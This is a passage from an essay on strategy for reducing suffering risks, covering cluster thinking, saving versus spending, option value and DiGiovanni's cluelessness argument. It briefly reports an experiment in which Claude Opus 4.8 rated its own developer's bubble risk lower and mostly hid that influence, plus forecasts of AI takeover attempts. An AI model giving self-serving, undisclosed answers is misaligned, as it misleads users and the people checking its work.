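Karnofsky illustrates the difference with two charities. One vaccinates children against rotavirus, and the other does research that might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then adjusts for possible errors. The vaccination estimate is cut by 50% twice, leaving a quarter of it. The space estimate is cut by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, and it can easily be that high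 when the potential benefit is an entire interstellar civilisation.

A cluster thinker treats the same estimate as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour, and gives it no more weight for a benefit 100,000 times as large than for one ten times as large. They weigh that point against the vaccination charity's more reliable estimate, better organisation and expert support, and the good record of similar charities.

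Karnofsky gives several arguments for making decisions in this way. Good forecasters tend to combine several models and worry when one gives a wildly different answer. He also imagines a drunk person who has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height. They should distrust the argument even if they can't find the flaw, and adjusting the numbers won't help, because they would be doing so with the same impaired judgement. He also thinks that expert opinion and common-sense morality are often good guides to the considerations people haven't thought of. He expects those considerations to account for most of the effect of a donation.

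A cluster thinker would be reluctant to let the 100 units decide the choice in the table, since they come from a single uncertain model. This favours the broad project if people have several independent reasons to think it good. But cluster thinking also gives weight to what seems normal, which counts against trying to reduce suffering in other galaxies. Applied strictly, it might lead the funder to reject both projects and buy vaccines instead. Karnofsky doesn't want people to dismiss every strange idea. He admits that he at first underestimated several, including concerns about global catastrophes, because he hadn't realised how much research lay behind them. He recommends sequence thinking for generating and examining ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice.

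DiGiovanni replies, in his essays on unawareness, that cluster thinking doesn't tell us how to compare interventions when all our models may be missing important factors. Even if we can tell which model is missing the least, it may still miss too much to guide us, and we would need a reason to trust what it implies about an intervention's total effect. We could point out that common-sense rules or conventional strategies have worked in the past, but they worked in familiar circumstances, so this reason faces the same objection as the altruist of 1800. DiGiovanni allows that cluster thinking may still be better than sequence thinking.

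His reply seems strongest against using cluster thinking to show that broad work is good. Expert opinion can't contribute much when so few people have studied s-risks, and there is no record of similar projects to consult. His reply is weaker against Karnofsky's warning about basing a whole decision on one enormous, uncertain number, because a funder can follow that warning without believing that the remaining considerations are reliable.

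### Projects between the extremes

Funders can also divide their money between targeted and broad work. If benefits are proportional to spending, splitting the budget equally between the original projects prevents 65 units if the model is right and 2.5 if it is wrong. Any split that gives the targeted project no more than 60% meets the "never below zero" standard. Under minimax regret, the best share for the targeted project is about 74%, which limits regret to about 18 units, less than for either project alone. This approach fails if the broad project can backfire badly, or if a project needs the whole budget to achieve anything.

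A first comparison can also suggest better options. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* uses the example of flood protection, where analysts might test several policies in many plausible futures and then use the results to devise a new arrangement of walls. People working on s-risks could similarly look for a targeted project that helps with several pathways. Coordination between AI companies might be one. It could reduce the pressure to neglect safety in a race, and DiGiovanni notes that it could also make conflict less likely between AI systems that would otherwise be trained separately, with incompatible bargaining standards. These benefits rely on different models, so a mistake in one model wouldn't remove both, and the project still involves only a few companies.

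### Conditions that favour each class

According to DiGiovanni, people may prefer broad work if they find the proposed causes of s-risks too speculative, think predicting an action's long-term effects is generally hopeless, and believe they can limit backfire risks without a narrow target. These views are hard to hold together, because someone who can't predict long-term effects will also struggle to show that a broad project's side effects are harmless.

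The choice between broad and targeted work depends heavily on how much time is left before lock-in. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about the present, and each decade brings a 20% chance that some change makes it obsolete. The chance that it still holds is about 31% after thirty years and 25% after forty, just below the 26% the targeted project originally needed. Broad work is therefore favoured when lock-in is distant. Having less time favours targeted work, partly because broad work relies on changing values and institutions, which happens slowly. If the broad project only had time to prevent 5 units with the model right and 2 with it wrong, the targeted project would have the higher expected value whenever *p* was above about 0.11.

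Many of the lock-ins that worry s-risk researchers involve AI. DiGiovanni cites a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. AI has advanced quickly since then, which is a reason to expect an earlier date and so to give more weight to targeted work on AI.

Good evidence about a pathway also favours targeted work, particularly if people can test parts of the model now. Karnofsky says that sequence and cluster thinking converge when an expected-value calculation is reliable enough, so both kinds of thinker should accept a well-tested model. If the only evidence is a plausible story, a broad project may be better, but only if there is some independent reason to think its side effects are good.

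Finally, it matters how much other people are already doing. According to the EA Forum, Ord thinks that narrow work on risks to humanity's survival is so much more neglected that even people who disagree about its merits should favour it. Extra money usually achieves less in a crowded field, so a new funder of the broad project may achieve less than earlier ones did. This applies much more to economic growth or better government, which millions of people already promote, than to spreading concern for suffering in the far future, which hardly anyone works on.

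## Research, saving and waiting as robust choices

Someone who can't decide between targeted and broad work could leave the decision to people who will know more. If our models of the future are wrong, our successors may have better ones, and we can pass on knowledge, money and concern for suffering to them. This avoids having to say which pathways to s-risks are real, but we still have to predict how our successors will use what we give them.

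### Leaving hard questions to successors

Tomasik calls this "punting to the future" and thinks that on many questions we have basically no other choice. He compares acting on today's understanding to Socrates trying to work out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates could not have made progress on that question, but he could have encouraged people to think about intellectual topics in general, which would have helped eventually. Tomasik expects discoveries in physics, neuroscience and ethics to change our views just as radically.

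He worries that our successors may not share our values, so he wants to pass those values on in broad outline, without locking in a moral view that would look silly to people who understood the universe better. This is hard because a statement precise enough to preserve much of what we value may also preserve our mistakes.

He also warns against a sudden explosion of knowledge in which one party overrides what everyone else cares about. People would then know more but lose the ability to decide together what to do with that knowledge.

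Tomasik points out that research on a concrete problem can prepare successors, just as work on general goals such as wisdom can. Studying how to help wild animals today might make people more cautious about spreading wildlife to other planets, even if none of the specific findings apply there.

### Capacity building

Baumann sees a strong case for making capacity building a main priority, by which he means ensuring that compassionate people in the future will be better placed to reduce suffering. He wants a community that cares and knows a lot about the subject, but he thinks it would be a mistake to aim only at convincing as many people as possible. The community also has to last, so he includes healthy social norms, contacts with relevant people outside it, and research on how best to reduce s-risks. More recent work from the Center for Reducing Suffering also considers what helps people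 do this work in a healthy and sustainable way.

DiGiovanni suggests writing detailed resources on the causes of future suffering and studying fields such as economics, history and machine learning. In his survey, he presents capacity building as another possible answer to cluelessness, because future people will know more about the dangers they face. But they will also have less time to prepare. We would still need to work out which conditions would help them reduce s-risks, and which would hinder them or make s-risks more likely. A handbook on how AI systems might threaten one another could help a safety team prevent such threats, but it could also help somebody else make them.

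### Movement building and influence

In his 2025 essays on unawareness, DiGiovanni distinguishes high-footprint from low-footprint capacity building. High-footprint measures deliberately change a lot in the wider world. They include building a movement, spreading values, and gaining influence over how people develop and govern advanced AI.

The argument for them is that the future will probably go better by our standards if more of the powerful agents in it share our goals. This seems to hold whatever the details turn out to be. If opponents of factory farming increase their share of a parliament from 5% to 30%, they will probably win more protection for animals, even if nobody can predict which bills will come up.

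DiGiovanni replies that the amount of power our values keep into the far future is a very coarse variable. It depends on access to advanced AI, influence over governments and armies, bargaining strength, how easily the values spread, and the ability to lock them in. He sees no reason to expect that increasing one of these won't reduce another by more. For instance, a movement might attract followers with a dramatic message that makes officials stop trusting it. Publicity can also attract the wrong people, which he thinks is a problem for movements concerned with AI risk.

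His objection is mostly about implementation robustness. Even if we are right that more influence for compassionate people would be good, we may be unable to tell whether a campaign will increase it in the long run. In the parliament, we can count the seats after each election, but we can't check how much influence a movement will have after an AI takeover or the settlement of space.

### Saving money and sharing research selectively

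Low-footprint measures are meant to change as little as possible for now. DiGiovanni's examples are saving money, connecting selectively with influential people who have very similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively. Someone who gains money or information while everything else stays the same should later be able to do something better than anything they could do today.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, $1,000 invested at 5% a year becomes about $17 million after 200 years. Baumann (2020), in *Thoughts on patient philanthropy*, cautions that high returns require risky investments, so a risk-averse saver should count the lower, guaranteed return they would accept instead. He still thinks saving may appeal particularly to people who focus on suffering.

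Saving also assumes that people will spend the money at least as well later as they would now. MacAskill observes in *When should an effective altruist donate* that we readily accept this assumption elsewhere. Altruistic students spend four years at university to do more good afterwards, and hardly anyone thinks Harvard should spend its whole endowment over the next few decades.

DiGiovanni agrees that low-footprint measures could help our successors find interventions that look good to them. But we have to judge the measures from our own position, including their side effects, and he describes two ways they could do harm:

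- A donor sets money aside for future opportunities. Others follow the example and save money that they would otherwise have spent on an urgent project, which would have done a great deal of good.
- Somebody spends their free time thinking about whether an intervention is robust, instead of thinking about virtue ethics. This makes some strategies more prominent in their mind, and they later attempt one that is worse than what they would have done otherwise.

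He expects these examples to seem like nitpicking. He thinks this is because we give too much weight to the effects we intend and imagine our future selves as perfectly consistent with who we are now.

A donor who saves $10,000 without telling anyone can reasonably assume that nobody will copy them, but whatever they eventually fund will still have effects. If they can't tell today whether any project would reduce s-risks, they need some reason to think they will be able to tell later. Having more money doesn't give them one, but research might, so the case for saving depends partly on how much they expect to learn.

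Our successors might also repair the damage if something we do now backfires. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* explains how a portfolio can look good on every worldview we find plausible even if no single part of it does, because one part makes up for the harm another might do. By the same logic, we could take some risks today and leave our successors the means to correct the results. DiGiovanni answers that this fails if the harm is irreversible by the time our successors know how to fix it, or if nobody with our values has power by then. For example, a clumsy campaign for digital minds might provoke a law that treats them as property. A later movement could repeal the law, unless an AI system had already locked it in.

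### Strategic readiness

A group can also develop an intervention now and decide later whether to use it. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) describes the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on "strategic readiness", or understanding when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. The Center planned to use scenario planning and "nearcasting", which means working out what would happen if advanced AI arrived soon in a world much like today's. It would then model an intervention's effects to find the conditions in which it should go ahead.

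Suppose researchers have a proposal for how AI systems should settle disputes. If current models misunderstand it, promoting it now might lead AI companies to adopt a crude version that is hard to undo. The researchers could wait until models pass a test of whether they understand the proposal and the companies have someone who can check the details.

For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to identify the conditions under which its work on AI personas and bargaining would be safe to implement. This included analysing how the work could backfire and monitoring which real-world developments would signal that it was time to act. Much of the research is unpublished. DiGiovanni's public memo on outcome and implementation robustness summarises part of it but doesn't name any developments that should prompt action. Keeping such research private lowers its footprint because people can't misuse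 research they haven't read, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

The Center also had few people available for the work and wanted to hire one researcher to keep it going in 2026. That summer, the Center on Long-Term Risk described its research as two streams, personas and safe Pareto improvements. One of its eight summer fellows was working on wider s-risk strategy.

The Center planned to spend most of its research effort in 2025 on what Taylor and Cook call capacity-building research. These were experiments on language models, chosen to develop relevant expertise and create opportunities to work with AI companies. They wanted the Center to be known as a leader in one such area by the end of the year. This research has a fairly high footprint, because it builds a reputation only if other people read and use it.

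Some of the successors may be AI systems. Taylor and Cook expected AI companies to build excellent research engineers but to neglect assistants that could help with strategy. In his research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, DiGiovanni plans to leave some less urgent theoretical questions to such assistants. In April 2026, however, he found that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

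Better reasoning wouldn't remove Tomasik's worry about values. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists an experiment by Jan Betley, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, which developed it, than if it was OpenAI, and it mostly didn't disclose that the choice of company had influenced its answer. Answers about s-risks are even harder to check than answers about investments, so a similar bias in an AI research assistant could go unnoticed for a long time.

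AI policy offers a more public example of preparing without yet acting. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that slowing the automation of AI research would do more good than harm. They suggest specifying thresholds at which automation is likely to pose severe risks, and giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research only if automation crosses one. This will be impossible without preparation now, so they recommend steps that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely. Governments can at least measure how much AI research is automated, but it is harder to define a threshold for something like whether AI companies would use a bargaining proposal responsibly.

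### What waiting costs

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more "quasi-option value". *Option value: an introductory guide* traces the idea to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, and notes that it doesn't require risk aversion.

The hypothetical intervention from the first section shows why. It has a 70% chance of preventing 100 units of suffering and a 30% chance of adding 200, so acting now prevents 10 units in expectation. If research could reveal whether the intervention would backfire, we would go ahead only when it was safe and prevent 0.7 × 100 = 70 units in expectation. Waiting would then be better even with an 85% chance that lock-in came before the research was finished, since 15% of 70 is 10.5. If the research caught only half of the cases in which the intervention would backfire, waiting would prevent 70 − 0.15 × 200 = 40 units if the research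 finished in time, so it would be better only if the chance of being too late was below 75%. If the research couldn't change our decision, any delay would reduce the expected benefit.

Waiting for research can look robust even if we don't know the probability of success, as long as we assume that the research has no side effects. If the probability is anywhere between 0.55 and 0.8, acting now is worth between −35 and +40, while perfect research with a 50% chance of coming too late is worth between +27.5 and +40. If the research could also do up to 30 units of good, or up to 30 units of harm, for example by spreading dangerous ideas, its range becomes −2.5 to +70, and the sign is again unclear. DiGiovanni objects to low-footprint measures because we can't rule out side effects of this size.

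How long we can safely wait depends on when lock-in might happen. Baumann argues that moral circle expansion may not be urgent if we can gather more information and still do it later. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that there may be very little time. He expects AI progress to become much faster within a year or two as AI systems automate AI research, and thinks a group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 and might succeed. If he is right, a ten-year research programme will probably finish too late to affect how people handle the arrival of such systems.

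The same applies to savings. Suppose a dollar does the same good whenever it is spent before lock-in, and none afterwards. At a 5% return, saving beats spending now only if the chance of lock-in is below about 4.8% a year. If the chance is 10% a year, $1,000 saved for ten years grows to $1,629 but has only a 35% chance of still being useful, so its expected value is about $568. If people also learn enough to make each dollar 10% more effective every year, the expected value is about $1,470, and saving is better than spending now.

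Believing that lock-in is near doesn't by itself mean we should spend everything today. *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* leans slightly more towards recommending saving to people who think the next few decades are critical than to people with longer horizons, though it doesn't treat either recommendation as robust. Someone who expects the decisive opportunities to appear in three years may want to have money ready for them.

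### Survival and option value

The argument that moral uncertainty favours preventing human extinction also relies on option value. Better-informed descendants could still choose not to settle space, or even to end civilisation, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* (2023) objects that our descendants are least likely to use this option in the futures where it is most needed. People who can reflect carefully, agree on a plan and give up something they want for moral reasons will probably have avoided the worst outcomes already. In a future under a sadistic dictator or an indifferent AI, nobody with the power to stop would want to.

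Suppose humanity survives, and there is a 60% chance that careful, compassionate people control the future. Their future contains 10 units of suffering by default, while any other future contains 1,000. The expected total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 406 units. If the careful people use their option to prevent all the suffering in their future, the expected total falls to 400, a reduction of about 1.5%.

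The post quotes Lukas Gloor, who made a similar argument in 2018 but doesn't dismiss option value altogether. He thinks some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and that our descendants might discover a crucial consideration that changes which risks matter most. He also thinks we are plausibly better placed to reduce the most pressing risks now, partly because it may be too late to do so later.

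Commenters on the post add that keeping options open includes keeping bad options open, such as losing control of the future, and that it matters whose options they are. One commenter would trust their own future self much more than humanity as a whole, because even thoughtful people might accept enormous suffering for the sake of other values or endorse harsh retribution. It would hardly be reassuring if an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips first reflected on what color to make them.

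These objections apply to relying on humanity's survival to prevent s-risks. They don't show that extinction would be better, and the post explicitly rejects increasing extinction risk. It recommends putting some effort into improving the futures in which humanity survives. The objections also don't count against every way of keeping options open. For instance, DiGiovanni wants AI developers to avoid accidentally ruling out safe Pareto improvements, which would require little of them and doesn't depend on all of humanity becoming wiser. But preventing a lock-in, even an undesirable one, isn't always good, because a mediocre lock-in might be the only thing preventing a much worse one, as the discussion under the post points out.

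## Whether any intervention passes the test

Targeted projects, broad projects, research and saving could all have side effects that outweigh their benefits. In his 2025 essays, DiGiovanni argues that nothing currently on offer escapes this problem. He thinks nobody is justified in saying that any action has better total consequences than another, or than doing nothing. His argument has four steps:

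1. We haven't conceived of many of the relevant possibilities, and we conceive of others only coarsely.
2. Our intuitions can't make up for this precisely enough to tell us which of two actions has better total consequences.
3. Explicit models can't either, because equally defensible assumptions lead to opposite answers.
4. The comparison is therefore indeterminate, and we should suspend judgement.

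"Total consequences" means the consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that interventions do more harm than good, and he doesn't extend the argument to everyday choices with local aims.

### Missing and blurry possibilities

Unawareness means not having conceived of some relevant possibilities, or conceiving of them only coarsely. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering that they could help bring about a scientific revolution. "Misaligned AI takes over" is a coarse possibility because it could describe a future with hardly any sentient beings or one full of suffering simulations.

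Ordinary uncertainty is easier to handle. Suppose action A saves one more life than B in one possible world, and B saves two more than A in another. If the first world is three times as likely as the second, A is better in expectation. We can make this trade-off because we know how many more lives the better action saves in each world.

Greaves and MacAskill don't think unawareness is fundamentally different, since in both cases we lack information and can still weigh the possibilities against one another. DiGiovanni replies that we can only weigh outcomes we can specify. We may be able to judge from our values how bad a particular future would be, but not the average badness of all the futures that "misaligned AI takes over" might describe. We would have to guess that average, and he thinks any precise guess would be arbitrary.

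### Why intuition doesn't fill the gap

We can be confident that eating a sandwich won't kill us, even though we can't list everything that might happen afterwards, because we understand how sandwiches affect people and people have eaten a great many of them safely. DiGiovanni argues that we have neither kind of evidence about how our actions will affect superintelligent systems or the settlement of space.

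Our record with large-scale questions is also discouraging. Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI seemed clearly good, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it. A project can also turn out to be harmful overall simply because it does less good than we expected. Suppose we expect a project to prevent 10 units of suffering, but it attracts people who would otherwise have prevented 8 units elsewhere. If it prevents only 7, total suffering is higher than it would have been without the project.

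One objection is that skilled forecasters beat chance with quick guesses about politics, without tracing every possible chain of events. DiGiovanni answers that politics depends on fairly familiar human behaviour, whereas the far future may depend on mechanisms nobody has thought of. The same forecasters give probabilities of AI catastrophe that differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

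DiGiovanni says we can't show that our intuitions are even slightly better than chance, which may be all they need to be, because we never see whether our judgements about total consequences were right. The intuitions might reflect the truth, but they might also reflect what we find interesting or what our friends believe. So an intuition is one more piece of evidence to weigh, and it can't settle how to weigh the others.

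### Expected value with a catch-all

DiGiovanni replaces ordinary expected value with unawareness-inclusive expected value, or UEV. An idealised calculation would go like this:

1. List the hypotheses you are aware of, so that they don't overlap.
2. Add a catch-all hypothesis for every possibility that the list leaves out.
3. Describe finer versions of each hypothesis, as rough stand-ins for the possible worlds it covers.
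4. Give each finer version a precise value.
5. For each action, use a set of probability distributions over the finer versions, because the evidence doesn't single out one distribution.
6. Calculate the action's expected value under every distribution. The resulting set of numbers is its UEV.

DiGiovanni compares UEVs by the maximality rule, so one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution. If neither action is better, and they aren't equal under every distribution, they are incomparable.

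Two actions can be comparable even when each has a wide range of possible values. We might have no idea how much suffering the future contains, but if one action leads to 5 units less suffering than the other under every distribution, it is better.

DiGiovanni's example is advocacy for digital minds. A campaign could persuade people to treat such minds well, but public sympathy could also help misaligned AI systems gain power. The figures below are invented. The values count only suffering, and the last three columns show how many percentage points of probability the campaign adds or removes under three distributions.

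| Hypothesis | Finer version | Value | Mild takeover | Severe takeover | Hidden harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | They treat digital minds well | 0 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Humans keep control | They neglect digital minds | −100 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Misaligned AIs take over | They create few suffering minds | −20 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Misaligned AIs take over | They create many suffering minds | −800 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
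| Catch-all | Better stand-in | −10 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Catch-all | Worse stand-in | −500 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| **Change in expected value** | | | **+5.8** | **−2.0** | **−4.0** |

Under "mild takeover", the campaign prevents 0.06 × 100 = 6 units through better treatment and adds 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 units through the takeover. The "severe takeover" distribution differs only in what the misaligned AIs do with their power, and "hidden harms" differs only in the catch-all. Either change makes the total negative, so the rule doesn't determine whether to campaign.

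The campaign and doing nothing aren't equally good, though. If they were, any small improvement to the campaign would make it better than doing nothing. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 unit changes the results to +6.8, −1.0 and −3.0, which still leaves the two options incomparable.

### Can the evidence narrow the range?

A supporter of the campaign could reject the "severe takeover" and "hidden harms" distributions as unreasonable. DiGiovanni therefore has to explain why the evidence doesn't rule such distributions out.

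One reason is that the considerations we know of are probably a biased sample. The ideas we come across depend on our interests, what we read and who founded the communities we belong to. Suppose advocates know eight reasons for a campaign and four against. If they have noticed 60% of the reasons on each side, there are about 13 for it and 7 against in total. But if they have noticed only 20% of the reasons against it, there are about 20 of those, more than the 13 in favour. Reasons also differ in weight, so a real estimate would be even harder.

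Supporters can reply that if careful people have looked for ways the campaign could cause a disaster and found only far-fetched ones, there may be few plausible ones. Even the takeover story requires an AI that is misaligned, benefits from public sympathy and wouldn't have gained power without it. This reply has some force, but it depends on how likely the search was to find a serious problem if there was one. Few people have studied s-risks, and many of the relevant mechanisms may not exist yet.

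Breaking the future into smaller categories doesn't solve the problem either. For digital minds, DiGiovanni suggests sorting futures by how hard it is to identify sentience, how sympathetic the public is and how cooperative AI systems are. With three levels of each, there are 27 categories, and with ten features there would be 59,049. Nobody could assess them all, and each would still contain very different futures. Even when the public is sympathetic and sentience is easy to identify, advocacy might prevent atrocities against AI systems, or it might weaken the measures that keep dangerous ones under control.

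### Are simple arguments safer?

Another way to deal with missing possibilities is to trust simple arguments, because an argument with fewer steps can go wrong in fewer places. DiGiovanni attributes the best defense of this approach to Paul Christiano, who argues that the case for economic progress or better information requires a less detailed picture of the world than more elaborate arguments do.

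DiGiovanni agrees that a particular effect is less likely if it takes many steps to produce. But all the complicated effects together could still matter more than the simple ones. Suppose each event could cause three others, each with a 50% chance. Any particular chain of five steps has only about a 3% chance of happening, but there are 243 such chains, so we should expect about 7.6 effects five steps away, compared with 1.5 one step away.

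If each event could cause only one other, the expected number of effects would halve at every step and simple effects would dominate. To rely on simple arguments, we therefore need a reason to think that complicated effects die out, or that their benefits and harms roughly balance. DiGiovanni finds neither reason convincing. He also rejects the assumption that unknown effects cancel out, and the defences of lock-in strategies, capacity building and cluster thinking. He therefore knows of no plausible argument that any strategy passes the test.

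### How much imprecision is reasonable

Greaves and MacAskill accept that credences may be imprecise but don't think they are imprecise enough to undermine longtermism. In their view, work on AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation under every probability distribution in any reasonable set. If they are right, even the lowest expected value is above zero, and this work passes by their standards.

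DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how much such work could backfire. They also count lives saved, so their claim wouldn't settle the question for someone worried about s-risks.

His own ranges are open to a similar challenge, since he must choose which distributions to include. He admits that the endpoints are somewhat arbitrary, but he considers this unavoidable when the evidence is vague. Choosing a single number would be more arbitrary still. Critics can fairly answer that a verdict of "indeterminate" may depend entirely on where he sets an endpoint.

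Other critics defend precise credences, arguing in part that people who treat options as incomparable can lose money through a series of permitted choices. Suppose a donor has set aside $1,000 for a campaign and can't compare the campaign with a research project. The donor moves the $1,000 to the research project, then gives up that grant in exchange for a $990 grant to the campaign. Each swap was between incomparable options, so each was permitted, but the campaign ends up with $10 less.

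DiGiovanni replies that the donor can refuse the swap that would leave them worse off than when they started. The argument against him assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, which he finds much less plausible than his own premises. He also rejects the argument that people must have a best guess because they have to choose something, since a forced choice doesn't show that total consequences favoured the chosen option.

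A further objection is that everyday decisions also involve coarse models and unforeseen events, so it is unclear why only large-scale comparisons should be indeterminate. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. A comparison becomes indeterminate when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This principle is clear, but people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

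We can reach a verdict by using precise credences, but it may depend heavily on which ones we choose. If we give the three distributions in the digital-minds table equal weight, the campaign's expected value is about −0.07. If we give "mild takeover" half the weight and the others a quarter each, it is +1.4. Anyone who accepts such a verdict should also include strange considerations that most people leave out, such as acausal trade, because they have no grounds for setting these to zero.

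### Setting aside what we can't weigh

Jesse Clifton suggests a way to act without comparing total consequences. A donor may know that bednets save lives in the near term but have no idea whether their other effects are good or bad overall. On Clifton's proposal, those other effects give the donor no reason for or against donating, while the lives saved give a reason to donate. The proposal doesn't assume that the other effects add up to zero.

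Philosophers call the general approach bracketing but disagree about how to carry it out. Suppose policy A would leave Ann 3 units worse off than policy B. Under one probability distribution, A would also make Ben 10 units better off and Cal 2 units worse off. Under another, Ben would lose 2 and Cal would gain 10.

- **Top-down bracketing** looks for the largest group for which the total effect is clear. All three people together gain 5 units from A under both distributions, so it recommends A.
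- **Bottom-up bracketing** considers each person separately. It is unclear whether A is good for Ben, and likewise for Cal, so their interests drop out. A is clearly bad for Ann, so it recommends B.

Kollin and colleagues rejected the bottom-up version in a 2025 paper. An essay by Impartial Partially defends it, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people rather than from totals. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), which includes the judges' comments, the essay shared second prize in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. DiGiovanni, one of the judges, became more favourable to the bottom-up version after reading the essay, but he doubts that it would guide many real choices. Bednets probably help some people in the far future and harm others, so we would still have to weigh these effects against each other.

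The bigger problem is that we can group effects in many ways. A supporter of the digital-minds campaign could say it clearly helps AI systems in the next few years, and set aside its other effects. An opponent could say it clearly makes at least one future with astronomical suffering more likely, and set aside the rest. Unless we have reason to favor one grouping, bracketing supports both positions.

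Even if philosophers solved this problem, bracketing might not help with s-risks. It tends to favour near-term work because we find the far future hardest to weigh. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni is more drawn to funding research on humane slaughter of invertebrates than to vegan advocacy, which has many ambiguous effects on wild animals. He acknowledges that the slaughter research could still backfire badly on future digital minds. Bracketing may therefore give people who care about suffering something to do, but only if they disregard the suffering that makes s-risks so important.

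### The competition essays

The competition took place on the EA Forum in August 2026 and attracted 76 essays. The judges were DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen. They didn't award a separate prize of up to $50,000, since no entry had significantly changed their minds.

Thornley (2026) argues in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* that we can rule out some actions even with very imprecise credences. Suppose nobody can give a probability for some claim about AI. One project prevents 100 units of suffering, but only if the claim is true. A rival project prevents 100 units, but only if the claim is false. A cautious project prevents 40 units either way.

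Neither bolder project beats the cautious one at every probability. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them prevents 50 units in expectation whatever the probability is, so it is better than the cautious project under every distribution. If real choices have this structure, a preference is sometimes justified.

Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, but such actions can be hard to find. The essay proposed testing an action by comparing it with slight variations, such as a $5.00 donation with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. If reflection could never show that donating $5.00 was better than both, we could rule it out. A commenter pointed out that the three might be equally good, and Thornley accepted that the test doesn't work.

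Clifton found the argument neat but thinks being best under one distribution is very weak support for choosing an intervention. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another that favours campaigning for a pause. This is a serious drawback for people looking for robust interventions, because the rule can favour a bold gamble over a project that does some good in every case.

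In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Vinding objects that, under the maximality rule, a single probability distribution that ranks the options differently can turn a clear preference into no preference. He would instead let justification come in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths.

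If an intervention is worth between −35 and +40 compared with doing nothing, that range has a midpoint of 2.5 and a half-width of 37.5, so the intervention scores about 0.07. One worth between −1 and +99 scores 0.98. Under the maximality rule, both are incomparable with doing nothing, although the case for the second seems much better.

Clifton mainly worries that nobody knows where the ranges end. If the lower limit of −1 were really −101, the score would fall from 0.98 to −0.01. Mogensen adds that the maximality rule gives a yes-or-no answer about which option to prefer, and he isn't sure how a graded answer would replace it. Still, Vinding's approach seems useful where people broadly agree on the limits, because it distinguishes a small chance of backfire from complete ignorance.

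Many of the essays in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) instead dispute the standard of justification, which DiGiovanni had made explicit in his June 2026 summary. By this standard, to prefer A to B because of their total consequences, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. Critics object that ordinary people can have good reasons for a choice without knowing what this idealised self would think.

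DiGiovanni has since clarified that he requires only an expectation about what the idealised person would conclude, not knowledge of it. He also accepts that we have some reasons for particular actions, such as the chance that a campaign might protect digital minds, but he claims we can't tell whether these outweigh the reasons on the other side. An objection to the standard therefore has to explain why the reasons we happen to know about should decide the matter when we have grounds to think that others are just as weighty.

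*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) suggests that we often lack a calculation. We may already have all the relevant facts but not have combined them, as when someone points out an effect on animals that we could have worked out ourselves. On this view, our estimates are what a limited reasoner has calculated so far, and a new argument supplies a calculation we hadn't done. This describes many past reversals well, but if each new calculation tends to reverse the last one, we still need a reason to trust the latest result.

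*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* warns against moving from "this question is difficult" to "nobody can form a reasonable judgement about it, however carefully they investigate". The warning applies to anyone who treats cluelessness as permanent, but DiGiovanni's conclusion is about what we can justify with our current understanding. He says he would welcome an argument that some strategy is better.

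### Does a focus on suffering help?

People who care only about suffering don't have to decide how much happiness would make up for a miserable life, which removes one source of imprecision.

But the digital-minds table includes only suffering, and the sign of the campaign's effect still changes. The reversals come from uncertainty about what misaligned AIs would do and about what the catch-all contains. DiGiovanni says his conclusion doesn't depend on particular values, as long as those values give weight to everyone's welfare, however distant.

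He also mentions an argument that preventing human extinction could reduce suffering overall, though it may look bad on a purely suffering-focused view because the survivors could spread suffering through space. Some people argue that our decisions are correlated with those of agents elsewhere in the universe. If we cooperate with people who want humanity to survive, that may be evidence that distant agents will cooperate with those who want less suffering.

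Limiting an aim in time and space would help more. Someone who only wanted to prevent suffering in one company's AI systems over the next five years would face far fewer unknown mechanisms, and might be able to learn from mistakes. But the aim of preventing suffering on a cosmic scale cannot be limited in this way.

Safe Pareto improvements probably come closest to passing, but their guarantee covers only the bargaining parties, not other beings or the side effects of promoting the idea. DiGiovanni can consistently call these improvements unusually robust and deny that promoting them passes, because robustness comes in degrees and the test requires a benefit under every distribution.

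### Choosing when nothing passes

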